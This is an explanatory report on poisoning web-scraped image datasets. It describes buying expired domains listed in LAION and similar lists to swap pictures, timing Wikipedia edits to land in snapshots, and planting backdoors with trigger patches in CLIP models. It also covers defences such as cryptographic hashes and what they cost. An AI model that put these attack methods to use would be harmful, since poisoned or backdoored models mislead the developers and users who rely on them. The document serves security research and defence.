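# How reliance on publicly scraped images exposes machine learning systems to outside manipulation

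## How models learn from scraped images, and what outsiders can know

An image model is a program that learns from example pictures to do tasks such as naming what a photograph shows or drawing a picture from a written request. Most of the examples come from the public web. Scraping is the automated copying of images and text from web pages, and a collector is anyone who gathers scraped images to train or supply a model. Collectors gather too many pictures to check by eye. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million captioned pictures, and one of the largest public collections has 12.8 billion. Almost anybody can put a picture on the web, which gives some influence to outsiders, meaning people who can publish or change web content but have no access to the collector's systems. They can alter pictures before a model learns from them. They can also study the same public pictures to work out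 which images will mislead a model after training.

### From a web page to a training set

A small-town newspaper's website might show a photograph of a stop sign. The page's code contains an image tag, which gives the address of the picture file and usually a short description called alt text. Screen readers read this text aloud to blind visitors. In this example, the alt text is "Stop sign on Mill Street".

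Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2008, saves them in roughly monthly snapshots. Collectors process these snapshots in different ways. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of one pipeline, run by LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets. LAION's software extracted image tags with alt text from the snapshots, downloaded the pictures, and dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. It then used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, with 1 as a perfect match, and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion. The cut-off is partly a matter of judgement. For the earlier and smaller *LAION-400M* (2021), LAION set it at 0.3 after people looked at examples.

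The stop sign has a fitting caption and gets through. LAION then published the picture's address, caption, dimensions, matching score and a few warning scores, and deleted the picture. LAION's *Questions, answered* calls such datasets "simply indexes to the internet". Anyone who wants to train on one must download every picture again. CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion samples, works the same way. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), its curators downloaded 16.8 billion samples, filtered them, and released a table of addresses with a script that fetches the images again.

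So the picture of the stop sign is downloaded at least twice, perhaps years apart, and only the address links the downloads. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, note that the owner of an address may have removed or replaced the picture in the meantime. They could still download 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in CommonPool's smallest version. They also point out that the list gives the address of the image file, which often belongs to a hosting company rather than to the site that displays the picture. Fifty domains supplied about 45% of the English-captioned images they studied. An outsider has little hope of controlling those hosts, but the remaining images are spread across very many smaller sites like the newspaper's.

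Addresses also stop working. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) crawled DataComp, CommonPool's parent project, for *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. By early April 2026 they had tried 372 million addresses, and about 76% returned a file. For 2.9%, nearly 11 million addresses, the crawler could not find the domain name. An outsider can sometimes buy such a name, as the next section explains.

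### What a model does with the pair

CLIP turns a photograph and its caption into two lists of numbers of equal length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one network for images and one for text together, on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows about 1.07 billion pairings of picture and caption, of which only 32,768 are real. Training pushes the embeddings of real pairs together and those of false pairs apart. If s_ij is the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j, the model gives caption j the probability exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ) of belonging to picture i, where τ is a parameter learned in training. The loss is the negative log probability of the true caption, averaged with the same calculation run from captions to pictures. The finished model can sort photographs into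 categories without special training. The user writes a caption for each category and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. CLIP recognises a stop sign only because similar pictures came with similar words in its training data.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers. The training program then adds random noise ε to the grid, with the amount set by a randomly chosen step t. The network takes the noisy grid z_t, the step and the caption y as input and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖². To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise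 it estimates, using the user's request as the caption. Stable Diffusion came out of this work, and its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B. If the training data for such a model included enough stop signs captioned "speed limit sign", the model would begin to produce stop signs when users requested speed limit signs.

Web captions matter less to these image-generating models than they once did. Oh and colleagues describe machine-written captions as standard. A second model generates a fuller description of each picture than the alt text provides. Some dataset builders keep both kinds of caption. Jasper Research's *MONET* (2026), which announces a public dataset of that name, reports that each image has up to five captions, the original and four by different models, and that training picks one at random. False alt text would then be used only about one time in five, while altered pixels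 would be used every time. The altered pixels would also pass through the captioning models, which an outsider might try to mislead as well.

### Why collectors publish lists

The alternative to a list is a dataset that stores the pictures as files. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) write in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many publishers avoid this because of storage, privacy and copyright. The images of LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, needed 12.9 terabytes for about 101 million pictures of modest size, and LAION-5B has nearly sixty times as many.

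Publishing a dataset as image files raises a copyright issue because it involves copying and distributing the pictures, whereas a list of links leaves them where their owners put them. Chandrasegaran and colleagues could distribute files because they took only pictures with permissive licences from Flickr and Wikimedia, a restriction that excludes most of the web.

Privacy is another reason to publish a list of links rather than copies of the images. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. If the owner deletes such an image from the web, it can no longer be downloaded through the list, whereas a stored copy would keep circulating. Publishing links also suits the publisher. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was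 responsible.

Some images on a list of links can no longer be downloaded. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, could fetch only 2.87 million training images from Conceptual Captions, which lists about 3.3 million. For the same reason, the experiments in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used a copy from 2021. Nobody can now change the images in that copy, although it would still contain any that an outsider had altered before 2021. A fresh download could also include images altered since then. The download software in *Theia* (2026) replaces dead links with others from the list and guards against broken files and error pages, but it would presumably accept an intact image of the wrong thing.

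### Public and private collections in 2026

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, to users who state their affiliation and agree to its terms. Copies of the original still circulate through file-sharing networks. Other lists remain public, and new collections continue to appear, including *WAON* (2025), which has 155 million Japanese pairs. Two large datasets of files, GPIC and MONET, appeared in May 2026. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) selected the data in *MONET* from 2.9 billion pairs.

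| Dataset | Size | What users receive | Where the images come from | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Addresses and captions | Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | Hong and colleagues |
| Re-LAION-5B | 5.5 billion | Addresses and captions, on application | Common Crawl, up to September 2022 | LAION |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | Addresses and captions | Common Crawl | Aubin and colleagues |
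| MONET | 103.8 million | Files and captions | LAION, COYO, Flickr and others; about 13% machine-made | Aubin and colleagues |
| GPIC | 101.2 million | Files and captions, without web addresses | Flickr and Wikimedia | Chandrasegaran and colleagues |

Datasets of image files still depend on the lists of image addresses. About 65 million of MONET's images came from two such lists, LAION and COYO, so MONET contains whatever those addresses returned on the day of the download.

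The leading commercial developers mostly keep their training data private. In 2024 LAION listed OpenAI's CLIP and DALL-E, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as closed models, and complained that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma publish their models without the data or the recipe behind them. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen once disclosed training on LAION's data. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have since become cautious about such disclosures, which makes it hard to tell how far current image generators depend on LAION. Some developers publish summaries of their data. Those of Qwen-Image, for example, report that 27.4% of its training images are designs and 12.9% show people, but outsiders can't tell from these figures which images were used. Disclosure laws, covered in a later section, have begun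 to require more.

Outsiders can still infer a good deal about private datasets. Lee and colleagues argue that CommonPool gives a view of commercial datasets too, because private collectors draw on the same web. Sometimes the collection method is public although the data are not. Radford and colleagues, for example, searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 image-caption pairs per query. A reader therefore knows which words would have made a caption eligible, and can guess that a few hundred planted pictures would make up a larger share of the pairs for a rare word than for a common one. More directly, Ramos and colleagues found images from every public test set they examined in the large training collections, and report that OpenAI's own check of CLIP's private data found overlaps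 of up to 21.5% with public test sets.

An outsider may not need the private data. When Schuhmann and colleagues trained CLIP models on 400 million LAION image-text pairs, the results matched or came close to OpenAI's. An outsider can prepare attacks on a closed model by using one they can inspect, called a stand-in model. Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar mistakes, so how well attacks carry over has to be tested by experiment, which a later section discusses. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular photograph entered a private collection, when it was downloaded, or which filters it had to pass.

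### Poisoned data and manipulated inputs

Suppose an outsider wants a model to mistake the stop sign in the Mill Street photograph for a speed limit sign. If the model has already finished training, the outsider has to change the photograph. Input manipulation means changing an image shown to a finished model so that the model misreads it. The change is typically a perturbation, an alteration of the pixels that is usually too small for people to notice, calculated to move the embedding of the stop sign towards that of a speed limit sign. The model is unchanged and still reads the original photograph correctly.

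In data poisoning, the outsider acts earlier, placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the outsider wants. In targeted poisoning, the outsider wants the model to misread one chosen image. The outsider might plant many pictures resembling the Mill Street photograph with captions about speed limits. A model that learned from them would misread the photograph even though nobody had altered it. The model would still read most other stop signs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal little.

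A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and an output that the outsider chose. To create one, the outsider can plant pictures of anything, as long as each contains the trigger, such as a small yellow square, and has a caption about speed limits. The trained model classifies the Mill Street photograph as a stop sign, but if someone pastes a yellow square into the corner, the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Adding the square to a picture of a dog would produce the same label.

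Planted pictures also differ in how suspicious they look. In "dirty-label" poison, the image and caption do not match, as when a stop sign has the caption "speed limit sign". A person would notice this at once, and a CLIP filter might catch it, but few people look at individual pairs in a collection of billions. The filter may also have run before the poison was added, since an outsider can swap a picture after the list is published. In "clean-label" poison, the image and caption appear to match. For example, a picture of a speed limit sign has the correct caption, but a perturbation has given it nearly the same embedding as the Mill Street photograph, so the model learns to associate the words "speed limit" with that embedding. Clean-label poison is harder to make, because the outsider needs a stand-in model to calculate the perturbation, but it is also harder to find.

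The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the outsider controls. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on unchecked data often need a rate of only 0.01%, or 40,000 pictures in 400 million, and that some have worked with a tenth of that. The 0.01% figure comes from research on outsiders who supply both pictures and captions, but someone who takes over an address in a published list can change only the picture. Experimenters usually measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the outsider wanted.

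### Four questions for every case

The cases in the following sections involve artists, face recognition companies and nuclear inspectors as well as attackers, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What does the outsider know? A published list gives exact addresses, while a private collection leaves the outsider to guess.
2. What does the outsider control? It may be the picture, the caption or both, for a handful of examples or for thousands, or only the image shown to a finished model.
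3. Who acts last? If the newspaper swaps its photograph after LAION has filtered it, the newspaper does. If the user then compares the download with a fingerprint of the original file, the user does.
4. What does a countermeasure achieve, and what does it cost? The fingerprint check stops the swap, but it also rejects the picture if the newspaper has merely resized it.

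## Buying the expired web addresses in LAION-400M and other image lists

Suppose the newspaper that photographed the stop sign closes down, and nobody renews its domain name. LAION's list still gives the photograph's address with the caption "Stop sign on Mill Street". After a while the name goes back on sale. The buyer can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the images receives that picture with the newspaper's caption. Carlini and colleagues, who first described the attack in 2023, call it split-view poisoning, because the publisher of the list and the person who later trains on it see different pictures at the same address. They measured how much of ten published lists pointed to domains that were for sale, recorded how often people still downloaded those lists, and tested what swapped pictures do to a model.

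### How the swap works

Domain names are leased for short periods, and an owner who stops paying, whether deliberately or by forgetting, loses the name. Criminals were exploiting lapsed names long before image lists existed. Carlini and colleagues describe how criminals have stolen data or spread malware by taking over the domains of closed banks, and domains from which other websites still loaded code. These attacks relied on continued trust in a name after its owner had changed. Programs that download the images on a list are exposed in the same way, because they fetch files from millions of addresses regardless of who now owns the domains.

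The publisher of an image list downloads each picture from its web address, and users download it again later from the same address. An outsider who takes over the address in between, and keeps it, controls what those users get. The outsider doesn't need to know when a download will happen, because they can keep paying to renew the registration.

The study assumes an outsider with little money and no special skill, who has read the published list but doesn't know how anyone compiles or downloads it. This outsider cannot add addresses, remove them or rewrite captions. To make a model take the Mill Street photograph for a speed limit sign, the outsider searches the list for captions that already mention speed limits, finds out which of those pictures were on lapsed domains, buys the domains, and puts a copy of the photograph at each of those pictures' addresses. Buying the newspaper's domain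 would not work, because the caption there is about a stop sign.

The swap also happens after the publisher has filtered the pictures, so only the user can still stop the attack, by comparing the download with some record of the original.

### How much was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in the ten lists in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found that it didn't exist, and as buyable if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, was also offering it in August. They left out names that squatters had bought for resale, since buying from a squatter tends to be slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each list an outsider could take over for $1,000. The last column below gives that share as a rough number of images.

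| List | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Roughly how many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
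| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The shares are small, but earlier poisoning experiments had often succeeded with 0.01% of the data, and $1,000 was enough to reach that level in every list. The three oldest lists, all collections of celebrity faces, had lost the most domains. Even COYO-700M, which came out on 30 August 2022 while the study was under way, had expired domains on the day of its release, and an outsider could have bought the ones hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse.

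At the prices one registrar was asking in July 2023, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,800 of its 408 million images, would cost $60 a year, about 0.15 cents per image. A domain costs much the same whether it hosted one image on the list or thousands, so the buyer starts with the domains that hosted the most. The remaining domains hosted fewer images each, so the average price per image rises as the buyer acquires more. The $1,000 in the table buys about 204,000 images from LAION-400M, at roughly half a cent each.

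The researchers bought some of these domains. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the summary of a talk on the study, Carlini says the purchases gave the team control of 0.01% of each dataset.

### Whether anyone still downloads the lists

Control of an expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people are still downloading the images. To find out whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each list, three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request on a server. The server ran for a year from August 2022 and received about 15 million requests a month, some of them from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset.

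The researchers therefore counted a dataset download only if a single internet address had requested at least 90% of the listed images on their six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for listed images. The first condition excludes people who wanted a few pictures, and the second excludes crawlers that copy everything they find. For Conceptual Captions, 2,401 internet addresses sent requests in a month, and only 64 met both conditions.

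In six months of records, more than 800 downloads passed the test, and the researchers could have poisoned any of them. LAION-400M was downloaded at least ten times a month, and even the least popular list was downloaded twice a month. The order of the requests supports the count. Visitors requested the pictures in the same random order as the lists, which is hard to explain unless they were working through them. Some downloads took a few hours and others took weeks. About three-quarters of the traffic carried the signature of one program, img2dataset, so a safety check in that program would reach most users.

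The true number was probably higher, because the test excluded anyone who spread a download over several machines or wanted only part of a list. Partial downloads are common for the largest lists, which are used mainly to make smaller ones such as LAION-Aesthetics.

People still download lists of this kind. Hong and colleagues report that users had downloaded the DataComp lists, which include CommonPool, 2.2 million times from the hosting site Hugging Face, including half a million times in October 2024. These downloads contain only the lists, and many of the people who made them may never have fetched the pictures.

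Oh and colleagues set out to fetch images from 941 million addresses in DataComp. About 76% of those tried by 3 April 2026 returned a file. Only 39.6% gave a usable image, mostly because the project rejected images less than 256 pixels on the shorter side, which removed 34.9%. Among the addresses that returned nothing, 6.5% refused the request and 6.4% reported that the file was gone. In both cases the website was still running, so there was no domain to buy.

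A buyer could still target the 2.9% of addresses whose domain name the crawler could not find. That is two to ten times the expired share of the big web lists in 2022, as expected when lists age. The comparison is loose, because a crawler may fail to find a name for temporary reasons, whereas the 2022 study required four failed lookups over three months. Missing names are also not necessarily cheap. In LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought control of only about a fourteenth of the images on expired domains. The crawl figures also can't show whether anyone has already bought a domain and swapped its pictures, because swapped pictures would count as successful downloads.

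### A trial with 1,000 swapped pictures

Earlier experiments, described in the next section, had poisoned CLIP models, but they used about three million training pairs and let the attacker write the captions as well. Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning still works on a list more than a hundred times larger when the attacker controls only the images. They used their own copy of LAION-400M so nobody else would receive a false image.

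The first goal was to make a model put a chosen picture in the wrong category. The researchers picked ten categories, such as "apple", each of which appeared in at least 1,000 captions on domains that could be bought cheaply. The domains they needed would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. For each category, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained the word with one unrelated picture. In the case of "apple", the copy of the list then paired that picture with 1,000 captions about apples, and training pulled the picture's embedding towards those captions.

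The second goal was to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter block harmless pictures. The filter uses CLIP to compare a picture's embedding with the embeddings of a set of unsafe concepts, and blocks the picture if any of them is too close. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and put each one in place of 1,000 images whose entries LAION had marked as unsafe. An outsider might use this method to get a company's logo or a politician's portrait blocked.

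They then trained one CLIP model on the altered copy. The model put six of the ten pictures in the intended wrong category, and the filter treated nine of the ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each attack used 0.00025% of the training data, a fortieth of the 0.01% that $60 would buy.

With only ten pictures per goal, six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. Training a CLIP model is expensive, so the researchers ran all twenty attacks at once, and the model's training data contained 20,000 false pairs, about 0.005% of the total. The attacks had different targets and probably did little to help one another, but the trial can't rule out a larger effect.

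The poison was also crude. Removing duplicates after downloading would reveal 1,000 copies of one picture, and scoring the pairs again with a clean CLIP model would show that the picture had nothing to do with apples. The description of the trial mentions neither check. An outsider could evade the first by cropping or recolouring each copy, but the second would be harder to evade. Replacing the old captions with machine-written ones would also help developers of image generators, provided that the captioning model sees the downloaded picture, because it would then describe the false picture correctly.

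### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues did not alter any public dataset. Their server returned an error for every image request, so a downloader skipped the picture, as it would have if nobody had bought the domain. The home page of each domain explained the study and offered to return it to its former owner, but no one accepted.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack, which should leave both a changed picture and a change of domain ownership since the list was published. They examined every domain with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files. One domain showed both signs, and it belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to a file, found two more domains. In both cases, the original owner had let the registration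 lapse, then registered the domain again and saved the pictures in a different format.

LAION-400M was harder to search because pictures on the web change often. By August 2022, 183 million of its images differed measurably from the originals, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers found no domain with both traces. They also inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and saw nothing malicious. This is fairly good evidence against a large attack before that date, but weaker evidence against a small one, since 1,000 swapped pictures would be easy to miss among 183 million changed ones.

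The researchers contaminated neither Wikipedia nor LAION, but some later accounts give the impression that they did. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes the study among four "prominent real-world" cases of data poisoning. The summary refers to "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION", and the case description refers to models that rely on "these contaminated training sources", though it also says that researchers "demonstrated" the attacks. *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, more accurately labels the study an exercise.

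No confirmed attack on an image list seems to have become public since 2023. None of the memorandum's other three cases involves such an attack. They are a chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016, a Russian-linked network that plants text in Wikipedia, and a laboratory experiment on drug doses. In slides for a talk on their study, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there had been some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but "almost no" real attacks.

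This is not very reassuring. A victim would have little reason to suspect anything, because the model would behave normally except on the outsider's chosen picture. The outsider could also let the domain lapse again after a few months, leaving false pictures in other people's copies and nothing at the address. There may also be easier ways to plant data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that comments planted on public web pages can end up in the finished training data of language models, and posting a comment is free. Planted advertisements did not reach the training data, because their content is missing from the text that crawlers save. The work concerns text, and an image posted in a comment would have to pass different filters.

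### What a fingerprint check stops, and what it costs

The remedy is a cryptographic hash function, a long-established tool in computer security. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string as a given one. The publisher computes h_i = H(x_i) for each original picture x_i and adds it to the list. The user's software computes the hash of each downloaded picture and discards the picture if the two hashes differ, so false pictures never reach the model, however many domains the outsider buys.

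*Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack that damages image classifiers by altering their training data, recommends the hash functions SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns against the older MD5. It has long been possible to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. An outsider could therefore publish a harmless picture, wait for a collector to list it, and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash and so passes the check.

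A hash proves only that a picture has not changed since the publisher computed the hash. If an outsider had already bought the domain and replaced the picture, the hash would match the replacement. Publishers who add hashes to an old list therefore need to compute them from a copy saved in the original download. Carlini and colleagues supplied backup hashes where they had such a copy or something close to it.

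When the researchers began, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes, and hardly anyone used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked the hashes, and PubFig's required a separate step. LAION-5B's hash covered only the text of the address and caption, so it would not have changed if the picture did. By 2024, after the researchers had contacted every publisher, six lists offered SHA-256 hashes of the images: four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions collections. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, but three more large datasets came out without hashes after the study first appeared. Hong and colleagues report, however, that CommonPool's table does include an image hash.

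People are reluctant to check hashes because the check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions files, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed. Websites routinely resize pictures, crop them, save them in newer formats or upload sharper versions, and a cryptographic hash can't distinguish these changes from an attack. A user who switched on the check would lose 62% of the pictures still online and keep a third of the original list, to block an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. The researchers say that LAION made its hashes optional because many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

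The reviewers who accepted the study for a security conference in 2024 raised a related objection, arguing that the attack exposes no new weakness because it works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Both points are fair. The weakness is elementary and has a known fix, but the fix has enough drawbacks that most users will probably leave it off.

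Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, work well against accidents, such as an error page in place of a photograph, but poorly against an opponent. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, typically by shrinking it to a small grey version and recording the broad pattern of light and dark. Unlike a hash of the exact file, it stays the same or nearly the same when a photograph is resized. But many different pictures can have the same hash, and the method of calculating it is public. An outsider can therefore adjust the pixels of a false picture, often without visible damage, until its hash matches the one in the list. Requiring a closer match would make this harder, but it would also reject more harmless changes.

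The search for past attacks suggests a compromise that would discard fewer images, although the researchers did not propose it as a defence. A user could reject changed pictures only where the domain has also changed hands. In Conceptual Captions, that rule would have flagged only three of the domains with more than ten images. It would depend on accurate registration records and would not stop an outsider who broke into a website without buying it.

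Other remedies change how people share the data. A publisher can distribute the image files instead of a list of addresses, if copyright and privacy allow. *ScatSpotter* (2024) distributes its small dataset of dog-dropping photographs through networks that identify a file by its hash instead of its location, so any change to the data produces a new identifier. For the web at large, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many sites. An outsider would then have to buy many domains for each false pair, but the rule would also exclude most of the web's one-off photographs, including the one of Mill Street.

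Looking for poison only after training is a poor substitute for keeping it out of the data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. They also conclude that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets it relies on.

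### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

A related attack, frontrunning, suits an outsider who can change a page for only a few minutes. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, joint guidance from allied governments' agencies named both attacks in May 2025. Wikipedia is the main example, since anyone can edit it and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a bad edit copied into a snapshot stays there even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues found that the timing was easy to predict, because the English edition made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Each snapshot therefore took about as long as the previous one to reach a given article. Predictions made this way were accurate enough to place an edit within an hour of the copying,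 on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. The researchers estimated that an outsider who chose the best moment for each edit could get false content into 6.5% of English articles, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves. The estimate is cautious about timing, but it leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, which would make an attack on that scale unlikely. One remedy is for Wikipedia to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an edit lasting the average 2.5 hours would miss the snapshot about nine times in ten. Another is to hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the bad edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither remedy would help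 much with neglected articles, where a false statement or picture can stay up for weeks.

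## Poisoning Conceptual Captions, and finding the poison

The buyer of a lapsed domain is limited to the captions already on the list, but someone who publishes new web pages writes the captions too. If a collector scrapes those pages, false image-caption pairs enter the training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how many such pairs it takes to mislead a CLIP model. They worked mainly with Conceptual Captions, which has about 3 million pairs, few enough for researchers to train dozens of models. Three false pairs were sometimes enough to make a model misread a chosen picture, and 300 could plant a backdoor. Poisoned pictures this rare are fairly easy to find, at least with some models, because they have so few neighbours like themselves. The same search also found a backdoor that nobody had planted.

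### How a few false captions move a picture's embedding

CLIP's training, as the first section explained, rewards the model for matching each picture with its own caption. For a batch of N pairs, with s_ik as the similarity between picture i and caption k, the full loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ) ] − (1/2N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ki/τ) ]

The first half of the loss measures how well the model picks the caption for each picture, and the second half measures how well it picks the picture for each caption. The negative logarithm is zero when the true match has a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A smaller τ gives small differences in similarity more weight. If two captions have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to a picture, the model gives the first a probability about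 2.7 times that of the second when τ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times when τ is 0.01.

Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does to a picture. Write u_i for the picture's embedding, v_k for the embedding of caption k, and p_ik for the probability that the model currently gives that caption. The first half of the loss pushes u_i roughly in the direction

v_i − Σ_k p_ik v_k

The push is towards the picture's own caption and away from other captions that the model rates as probable. Its strength is proportional to 1 − p_ii, where p_ii is the probability the model gives to the picture's own caption. If a photograph of a dog has a correct caption with a probability of 99%, the push has only 1% of its full strength. If a photograph of a stop sign has the caption "speed limit sign", the probability starts near zero and the push is close to full strength. A false pair can therefore push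 about a hundred times as hard as a true pair that the model has already learned.

If an outsider repeats the Mill Street photograph with captions such as "New speed limit sign on Route 9" and "Workers repair a speed limit sign", each caption pulls the photograph's embedding in a slightly different direction. The effects of "Route 9" and "workers" partly cancel out, but the effect of "speed limit sign" adds up because the captions share it. After enough training steps, the embedding lies close to that of "a photo of a speed limit sign", so the model classifies the photograph as a speed limit sign.

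The model could also reduce the loss by moving the captions towards the photograph, which would not help the outsider. Carlini and Terzis vary the captions for this reason. One caption is easy to move, but moving a range of captions about speed limits would also disturb the correct pairs that use the same words, so it is simpler for the model to move the one photograph.

Little in the training data counteracts the planted pairs. The target pictures came from the Conceptual Captions validation set, so the models never trained on them with their correct captions. Training also went through the data 30 times, so three planted pairs appeared 90 times, and each appearance could change how the model represented the picture.

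### Three pictures for one mistake, 300 for a backdoor

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random picture and a random category from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took captions containing the category's name from the training data, or used the 80 stock phrases that CLIP uses to classify pictures, such as "a photo of a basketball". They planted between 1 and 512 copies of the picture with these captions and trained 32 models. With only three copies among 3 million pairs, the attack worked 40% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in a thousand attempts. Targeted poisoning of an earlier kind of model, which learned from partly labelled data, had required poisoning about 0.1% of the training set, a proportion a thousand times as large.

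A backdoor requires more poisoned pictures because the model has to learn to respond to the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. Carlini and Terzis pasted a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard, about half a percent of the picture's area, onto many different pictures and gave each one a caption naming the target category. With 300 such pairs, 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. The embeddings of two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the checkerboard to both raised it to 0.78. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

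A trigger square of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, one of 4 by 4 worked, and enlarging it beyond 16 by 16 brought no clear benefit. With fewer than 300 poisoned pictures, putting the square in the same corner every time worked better. With more, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the square appeared in a new picture.

Larger models were easier to poison. The researchers never succeeded in backdooring a model with one million parameters, sometimes succeeded with five million, and succeeded every time with about thirty million. Current models are far larger than that, so this trend can't establish how vulnerable they are.

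### Count or share

Conceptual Captions is small by current standards. To poison LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, the outsider would still need only 300 pictures if their number is what matters, but 40,000 if their share of the dataset is. Evidence from text suggests that the number matters more. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor language models of quite different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on much more text.

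Carlini and Terzis had already run a comparable test on images. They kept the number of poisoned pictures fixed and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, training eight models for each setting. To save computing time, they measured how similar the trigger made unrelated pictures instead of counting successful attacks. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size, even though the poisoned share of the training set fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

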